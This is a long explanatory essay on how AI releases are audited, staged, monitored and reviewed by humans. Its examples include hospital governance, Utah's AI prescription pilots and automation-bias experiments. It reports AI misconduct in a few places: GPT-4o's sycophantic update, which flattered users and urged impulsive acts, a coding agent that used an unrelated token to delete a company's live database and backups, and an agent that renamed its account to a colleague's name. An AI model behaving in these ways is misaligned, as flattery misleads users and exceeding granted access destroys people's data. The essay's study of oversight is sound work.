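Schuett names three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, since staff may resent the questions and any flaw the auditors find could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. The value of an audit also depends on the auditors' skill and willingness to find fault, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett argues that companies should manage these problems rather than do without auditors, and recommends using outside assessors as well.

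Schuett also sets out critics' other objections to the three lines. The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and people in each line may take less care because the other lines exist. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. Some evidence supports internal audit alone, including a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. Those managers could be right, or being audited could have reassured them without reducing the risk.

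Frequent releases also make AI companies hard to audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would look back on about three releases. They compare audits of models with audits of a company's governance, including its release gates and the rules for overriding them. Findings about a model go out of date as soon as users discover new ways around its safeguards. The rules for approving releases change more slowly and are cheaper to audit. An auditor could take the last ten releases and check whether the right person approved each one, what test results they had, and whether anyone overruled an objection. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' existing outside checks covered such matters. That may change in Europe,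 where signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assuring the board that their management of systemic risks is adequate.

### Auditing one product before launch

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe how a company's staff could audit a single product during development. They illustrate the procedure with two invented clients, one that wants software to screen reports of child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles.

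In the first stage, scoping, the auditors read the product plan, confirm which principles the company has promised to follow, and ask who could be harmed. In the second stage, mapping, they identify who is building the system and who makes the decisions, interview these people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. Too many false alarms from the abuse software could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Even the photo booth, which seems harmless by comparison, might never photograph some autistic people, or people whose culture expects a more formal expression.

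In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that explain how the team built the system, including descriptions of the training data. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the team write it. For the smile detector, the data description shows that nearly four fifths of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a reason to test the detector on older customers. The fourth stage, testing, concentrates on the risks found in the earlier stages. In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from, and the company decides what to fix or whether to abandon the product.

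Raji and colleagues call internal auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Its main advantage is that employees can examine the data and design before launch, whereas outside critics often study a system only after it has harmed someone, and may see only its outputs. The auditors' records also give whoever decides on release more information than an accuracy score. But the auditors only inform that decision, and the procedure doesn't settle which products need an audit. The paper's examples are also invented, so they can't show how many errors such an audit would find, or how often a company would drop a profitable product because of its findings.

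### Hospital committees

Hospitals mostly buy or build AI for their own use, so their checks determine whether a model reaches their patients. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed the published advice on how to run such checks. The advice is generally to set up a committee of clinicians, data scientists, AI developers, experts in law and ethics, and patient representatives, which follows each model from selection to monitoring. Some hospitals might add specialist panels under an executive committee, so that people with computing expertise watch for faults after installation while others judge the clinical need.

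Such a mix brings different kinds of knowledge to the decision. A patient representative may not be able to assess an AUROC but may ask what happens to people the model misses. Including developers is more awkward because they know the model best, but under the banks' 2011 standard they would answer questions and leave the decision to people with no stake in it.

Duke University Health System in North Carolina has one of the few working examples that Hussein and colleagues describe. A model there must pass several checkpoints during development and use, and it can be stopped at any of them. The scheme covered 52 models when Duke published it, so it was being used in practice. To judge how well the checkpoints work, one would also need to know how many models the reviewers sent back or rejected, and how the approved models performed.

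Most of the advice suits large teaching hospitals, which can draw on their own statisticians and ethicists. Because a small rural hospital may have neither, Hussein and colleagues propose five levels of governance, from improvised arrangements to leading practice, so that each hospital can choose a target that suits its resources. This may help more hospitals set up some form of governance, but a committee without the skill to question a vendor's figures still can't offer effective challenge.

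### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case of a release gate failing. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

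Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are sets of stored test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations had the power to block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination, meaning invented facts, more to track progress than to block launches.
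- Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's checks measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The update had good scores, but a few experts had doubts about it, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It chose to launch, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

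The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, people were more likely to return daily to the new version, a measure that had become important to the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

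That last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed the problem among themselves but never put it in a formal report. If the decision-makers did hear the word "sycophancy", the company had noticed more of the problem than its own account suggests, and the decision to launch is harder to defend.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

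On either account, detection was poor. OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because both relied partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. Adding more users to the A/B test would not have fixed this.

Still, some testers noticed that something was wrong, and the launch went ahead anyway. By the banks' standard, they had the competence for effective challenge but not the influence. Even a good test for sycophancy might not have stopped the update, because OpenAI didn't then treat most problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. The company needed to change that rule as well as add the test.

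In hindsight the testers were right, but OpenAI has not said how often they feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. Suppose they have doubts about four updates in twenty, and one of the four is really bad. Holding all four for two weeks each would delay three good updates. That seems acceptable when a bad update reaches hundreds of millions of people, and the delay gives staff time to turn a vague feeling into a test. Permanently rejecting every update that felt odd, or giving every team a veto, would do much more to hold back good updates. A company that recorded each objection and what came of it could replace these invented numbers with real ones.

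### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised changes to both parts of the process. To notice more problems, it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, improve its other tests and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. Volunteers might well have helped in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery right away. But enthusiasts who sign up for early versions poorly represent the people flattery is most likely to harm.

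OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was experts' judgement and the A/B results looked good. That rule, if followed, would have covered the April decision. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say who could invoke the rule, who could overrule that person, or whether the company would record its reasons. It also did not address the incentives of the managers who decide on a launch. If they also answer for the number of users, they have a reason to decide that an expert's doubts are not serious enough to block it.

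The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was the late March update, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less inclined to agree with users and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.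 These results suggest that OpenAI learned to train and test for the problem. They can't show whether the new rule on blocking launches made any difference, because a better model might also have been approved under the old rules.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

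The best evidence for the new rule would be a launch that it stopped, but such cases are hard to find for any developer because companies have little reason to announce products they decided not to release. In one public example of a delay, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, as Schuett notes. This shows that a developer will sometimes wait when it has a product to sell, but not that a reviewer refused to approve the model or that anyone at the company had wanted to launch it sooner.

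## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A company that is unsure about a new model can release it in stages. A small share of users or cases gets the new version while the rest stay on the old one, and the company monitors the results and widens use as long as they stay good. Software engineers often call the first stage a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

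Suppose a bank wants to replace the chatbot that answers its customers' questions. Before starting, its engineers write down what will make them withdraw the new version, such as complaints at one and a half times the old rate, and who can withdraw it at any hour without approval. They then send a random 1% of conversations to the new version and compare the two versions on how often customers complain, ask for a human or get an answer that a checker marks as wrong. They choose conversations at random because, if they tested the new version only at a quiet rural branch, customers there might complain less about any chatbot. If the new version does no worse after a week, they raise its share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%. They keep the old version running during the release so that they can compare the two fairly and switch back if necessary.

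### How many uses it takes to find an error

An error that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 trial uses (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In 3,000 uses the chance is 95%, consistent with the rule of three. But the bank learns of the error only if somebody notices it. If customers recognise and report one wrong answer in ten, the engineers need about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of hearing about the error.

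Showing that the new version is worse than the old one takes even more data. If the old version gets 1% of answers wrong and the new one 1.5%, the bank needs about 7,700 checked answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.15%, it needs about 78,000 from each. A trial on two hospital wards will never produce that many checked answers, so it can reveal only common or dramatic faults.

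The harm done before a withdrawal depends on speed as well as on the error rate:

errors before withdrawal = uses per hour × share on the new version × error rate × hours until withdrawal

The number of errors a faulty release causes depends partly on how long it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and restore the old version. Take a service with 100,000 uses an hour and a new fault that strikes once in 1,000 uses. A full release causes 100 errors an hour, and a release to 1% of uses causes one. The difference in total errors is less than a hundredfold, because fewer errors also produce fewer reports, so the fault takes longer to notice. Suppose users report one error in twenty and the engineers investigate after ten reports. About 200 errors will then occur before anyone investigates, whatever the size of the release. That takes two hours at full release and more than eight days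 at 1%. If investigation and rollback take another 24 hours, the full release causes 2,400 further errors and the 1% release causes 24. The totals are about 2,600 and 224, roughly a twelvefold difference.

Staging therefore helps most when the company responds slowly, as companies often do. After OpenAI decided to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, doing so took about a day. The example of the 1% release also shows why a company shouldn't hurry through the stages. An engineer who expanded the release from 1% to 100% after two quiet days would have done so about six days before the tenth report arrived.

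### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. In October 2026 the Utah company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages, with less checking by doctors at each one. The last column below applies the rule of three to each stage, assuming 1,000 prescriptions a month in the final one.

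| Stage | What doctors check | Highest error rate consistent with finding no errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One: first 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Two: up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | About 0.6% |
| Three | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | About 3% for one month, 0.25% for a year |

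An error rate of 0.6% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions among 50,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm the errors cause. A cream that is too weak delays effective treatment by a few weeks, but one that harms an unborn child would be far more serious.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The app meets the first condition if doctors disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing among 100 patients, and a 37% chance of not appearing among 500. Because the doctors stop the bad prescriptions they recognise, a clean record in stage one is mostly evidence about the app and the doctors together, and the disagreements are better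 evidence about the app alone.

The doctors can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. If they see only the questionnaire and the photographs, they may make the same mistake as the AI about a patient who left something out. The company says stage one will last at least four weeks and stage two at least eight, so a side effect that takes months to develop could appear after both have ended.

The third stage can miss uncommon errors. Suppose a software update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, about ten patients get a wrong one, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is in that month's sample. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the wrong prescriptions outside the sample, but it won't catch a treatment that fails to work without causing side effects.

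Reviewing a case afterwards also can't stop the first wrong prescription from reaching its patient. Utah may soon write the distinction between reviewing before and afterwards into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under a draft the state posted in November, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for that individual before it reaches the patient. The doctors' reviews in stage one of the acne pilot would meet that test, unlike those in stage two.

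The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. It makes the company responsible for monitoring and forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore runs the product and collects evidence about it, while the state decides whether that evidence justifies continuing.

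An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, suggests how slowly such stages can move. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a clinician authorising every request. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

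That 91% is below the acne pilot's 95% target, but the comparison may be unfair to Doctronic. According to slides from the State of Utah, its reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two competent doctors agree on nine cases in ten, a 95% target may reward an AI for copying one group of doctors' habits. According to the same slides, one drug came off the list of drugs the AI may renew, which is a useful step short of withdrawing the whole system.

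The statistics don't determine where the stages should end. In a third pilot, run by Legion Health, a clinician reviews the first 250 renewal requests before completion and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 requests and 0.24% after all 1,250. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen seems less risky than starting a new one, yet this pilot checks more than twice as many cases before it moves to sampling.

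### Watching a model in use

A model can pass every stage and get worse later because its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. The inputs may change, as with the new blood analyser mentioned earlier, or the same inputs may come to mean something else, as when a new treatment saves patients whose blood results used to predict death.

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because they are available immediately. A program can count missing values, compare patients' average pulse this week with last year's and raise an alarm if they differ. But a change in the inputs may do no harm, and a model can fail while its inputs look normal. Outcomes are better evidence, but they come late. A sepsis diagnosis may take days, and a borrower may take years to default.

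While they wait for the outcome, people monitor proxies, which are quick measurements they hope will track it. A hospital might count the alerts its nurses dismiss, and a bank might count the customers who ask the same question twice. Proxies are easy to misread. If nurses dismiss fewer alerts, the model may have improved, or the nurses may have started accepting alerts without thinking about them.

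The number of alerts is a useful proxy, since a sudden rise creates work even if each alert is reasonable. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, cite a hospital that had to shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their own study, they trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on old records from two German hospitals and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. The AUROC didn't change significantly for any condition, and alerts didn't surge in the pandemic. Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, did shift for sepsis and delirium. But when they weighed the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones, the models were as useful as before.

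A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed that shift in calibration, but retraining its models at the first sign of the shift would have added the risks of retraining for no measurable gain. The threshold for an alarm therefore needs to be based on how much change would matter to patients.

Thresholds also have to allow for chance. Suppose the invented hospital has 30 sepsis cases a month and its model normally flags 60% of them, or 18. The number will fall to 13 or fewer by chance in about one month in twenty, so an alarm set at 13 will produce a false alarm every couple of years. If the model deteriorates and flags only 45% of cases, the same alarm will stay silent in about half of the months. A higher threshold would catch more of these declines but produce more false alarms. A hospital with 20 measures like this would already get about one false alarm a month, and after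 a dozen of them staff may investigate new alarms less carefully. Adding up the shortfalls over several months, as factories have done since the 1950s, detects slow declines sooner.

A model can appear less accurate because staff act on its alerts and prevent the outcome it predicts. Imagine that 100 patients trigger alerts and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Nurses treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the cases. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 40. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented will count as patients who were never at risk. Work by Kim and colleagues, included in the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that monitoring that accounts for the effect of treatment can prevent harmful retraining.

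The same review found little published research on monitoring in real use. Its search returned 628 separate records, but only 18 studies qualified, and few of those followed a model in live care. Most of the work came from rich countries, and radiology was the best-covered field. The review found no trial that had introduced a monitoring system and measured whether patients did better.

The live studies suggest that monitoring detects problems that a laboratory test would miss. Rohren and colleagues traced variation in false alarms to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images. Cook and colleagues found that some failures came from how images were routed to the algorithm, and the response included changing the routing rules and replacing a model. Neither study reports what share of all errors monitoring detects.

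*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 earlier reviews. Reviewers consistently recommended monitoring, but there was little agreement on alarm thresholds or on what to do when one is crossed. This is weak confirmation because the two 2026 reviews share their first three authors, and the 25 earlier reviews may rest on many of the same studies. The searches also stopped in February 2026, and the review of 18 studies didn't systematically cover vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports. More than half of the US hospitals that use predictive models say they evaluate or monitor them after installation, so hospitals probably do more monitoring than published research shows.

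### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a leading AI company can take weeks to establish that something is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that its Claude models had given worse answers since early August because of three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs them, though the models themselves were unchanged.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one fault at Anthropic that began on 5 August and sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers didn't immediately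 connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

By then the other two faults were also active. One was a misconfiguration that corrupted some outputs, and the other was an error in how a compiler translated part of the software for one type of chip. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic undid the misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the main routing on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began. It finished repairing the routing on the last outside cloud service on 18 September.

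Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first. It gave several reasons why these layers missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed. For instance, a coding agent may make a bad edit, see a test fail and correct it. The benchmark records a success, although a user would have noticed the extra steps. Privacy rules protected users by limiting when engineers could read their conversations, but this made the faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

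The release process for new models was unlikely to catch the fault, because no new model was being released. Tests on the live servers would have had a better chance of catching it. Engineers could send the same questions to every type of server each hour and compare the answers, without access to anyone's conversations. The account comes from the company at fault, and it gives the share of requests that were misrouted rather than the number of wrong answers, so the damage is hard to judge. Its description of the failed checks is still valuable because few companies publish one.

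Rolling back was quick once the engineers knew what to undo, but AI tools may now be making that diagnosis harder. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem, and 81% reported an incident or outage in the past six months that they linked to AI coding tools. The company that ran the survey, Undo, sells debugging software, so it benefits from such answers. The 81% figure is also consistent with a low failure rate per change, since a company that makes 2,000 AI-written changes in six months has an 86% chance of at least one incident even if only one change in 1,000 causes one.

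### Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping early prevents most errors only if they accumulate over time, and all the calculations about withdrawal are based on that assumption. Withdrawal may not help with an agent that has access to real systems, because it can do all its damage in a single action.

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the agent erased the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

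Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane pointed out that Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

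The agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that part of the story rests on the chatbot's own report. A model generates an explanation of its behaviour afterwards, and may be wrong about the cause. The missing confirmation and the location of the backups don't depend on that explanation.

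Any of several ordinary precautions would have prevented the loss or limited it:

- A token that could change only web domains would have made the delete command fail, whatever the agent intended.
- A backup in another account, beyond the reach of the agent's credentials, would have survived. PocketOS would then have lost only the bookings made since the last copy. Engineers also need to practise restoring from backups, because some turn out to be unusable.
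- A delayed deletion, which hides data at once but erases it only after, say, seven days, would have turned the disaster into an inconvenience.
- A person's approval could have stopped the command before it ran. The approval has to come through a channel that the agent can't operate. If the agent can tick the box itself, the confirmation protects against a slip of the keyboard but not against a bad plan.

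The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back. This was fortunate because, by Crane's account, the company had no working copy it could restore quickly by itself, and its customers needed those records to hand over cars.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state is different from restoring the data. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They found that returning the agents' own memory and plans to the moment before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

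In another reported case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Wiping the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account's name back. The problem is worse with payments, because an agent that has forgotten paying a bill may pay it again.

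In 72% of these failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through, so there was time to intervene. Wang and colleagues suggest that a separate checker reading this evidence could have caught many of the failures. Claude, an AI model, classified the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many false alarms such a checker would raise on runs that were going well.

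Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as emailing a patient's diagnosis, so they have to be checked beforehand. An organisation can keep these checks manageable by deciding in advance which kinds of action need approval. For example, an agent that takes 2,000 steps a day might read files, draft text and edit copies freely, and stop for approval only at the five steps that send information, make a payment or erase data.

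## Human review of individual outputs

Requiring approval before an agent makes a payment helps only if the approver can recognise a bad payment. Suppose an agent in an accounts office is about to pay a supplier £8,400, and a clerk sees only the supplier's name, the amount and an "approve" button. The clerk has nothing to check the amount against and will almost certainly press the button. If the screen also showed the purchase order, the clerk could see that the company had ordered only half as many chairs as the supplier billed for.

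A reviewer therefore needs information that the model lacked or ignored. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this "an independent basis for judgment", and adds that the review must come before the consequences and be able to stop them. Many reviews come later than that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers set limits for their agents beforehand and reviewed the work afterwards, but did little monitoring while the agents ran.

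Reviewers also need time, skill and authority. Their skill may fade if AI does most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early warning. Doctors' authority also carries legal risk, because they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a correct one.

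Finally, errors have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer attentive. A clerk who has approved 2,000 correct payments in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a more accurate model see fewer errors, so they may miss a larger share of those that remain.

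### Following a wrong suggestion

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and Sánchez describes it in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win their trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
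|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious. They may also have taken less care because no patient was waiting for the result. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so part of the problem may be how people respond to advice from any source.

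Doctors can catch more errors when a suggestion is easy to check. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients got unnecessary drugs. Clinicians did not accept the label in the other three quarters of cases, perhaps because many doctors can read an electrocardiogram themselves within a minute.

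A language model's advice on a complicated patient takes longer to check. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to judge its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained serious planted errors.

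Doctors who were offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, though it may have helped. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors and no group without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none.

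An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the nurse in the invented hospital might treat a low sepsis score.

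One trial in real clinics gives some reassurance that doctors don't copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a program to tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have noticed any.

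### Reviewers who feel sure

Reviewers miss many errors even when nobody has tried to win their trust first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten scales, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had replaced some of its ratings with false ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. An expert could have recognised 26 of these errors from the video itself.

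The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI's good ratings. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the experts still objected to only 55% of the planted ratings that were four points off (a 1 in place of a 5, or the reverse).

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI's rating contained a planted error (21% of the time) or was good (17%). Because they had recorded their own ratings first, an expert who kept a sound one was unaffected by the AI's mistake, whether or not they had spotted it. But in an office where the AI's rating stands unless somebody objects, 56% of the planted errors would have stood.

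False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. In the experiment, about six in ten of the experts' objections were justified, because roughly a quarter of the ratings analysed were planted errors. If only 1% of the ratings had been wrong and the experts had objected at the same rates, about 4% of their objections would have been justified. Real reviewers would probably object less often as errors became rarer, which would reduce false alarms but also let more errors through.

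*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two. In the other two, it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

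The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they handed in code that still had its defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a manager would have learned little by asking whether they had checked the code. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

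Skill in Python mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than others. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after one, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast vigilance fades.

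### How long to check

Reviewing everything thoroughly can cost more than the errors do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If the reviewer searches steadily, the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). An error found in review takes R minutes to fix, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

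q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ) > 1

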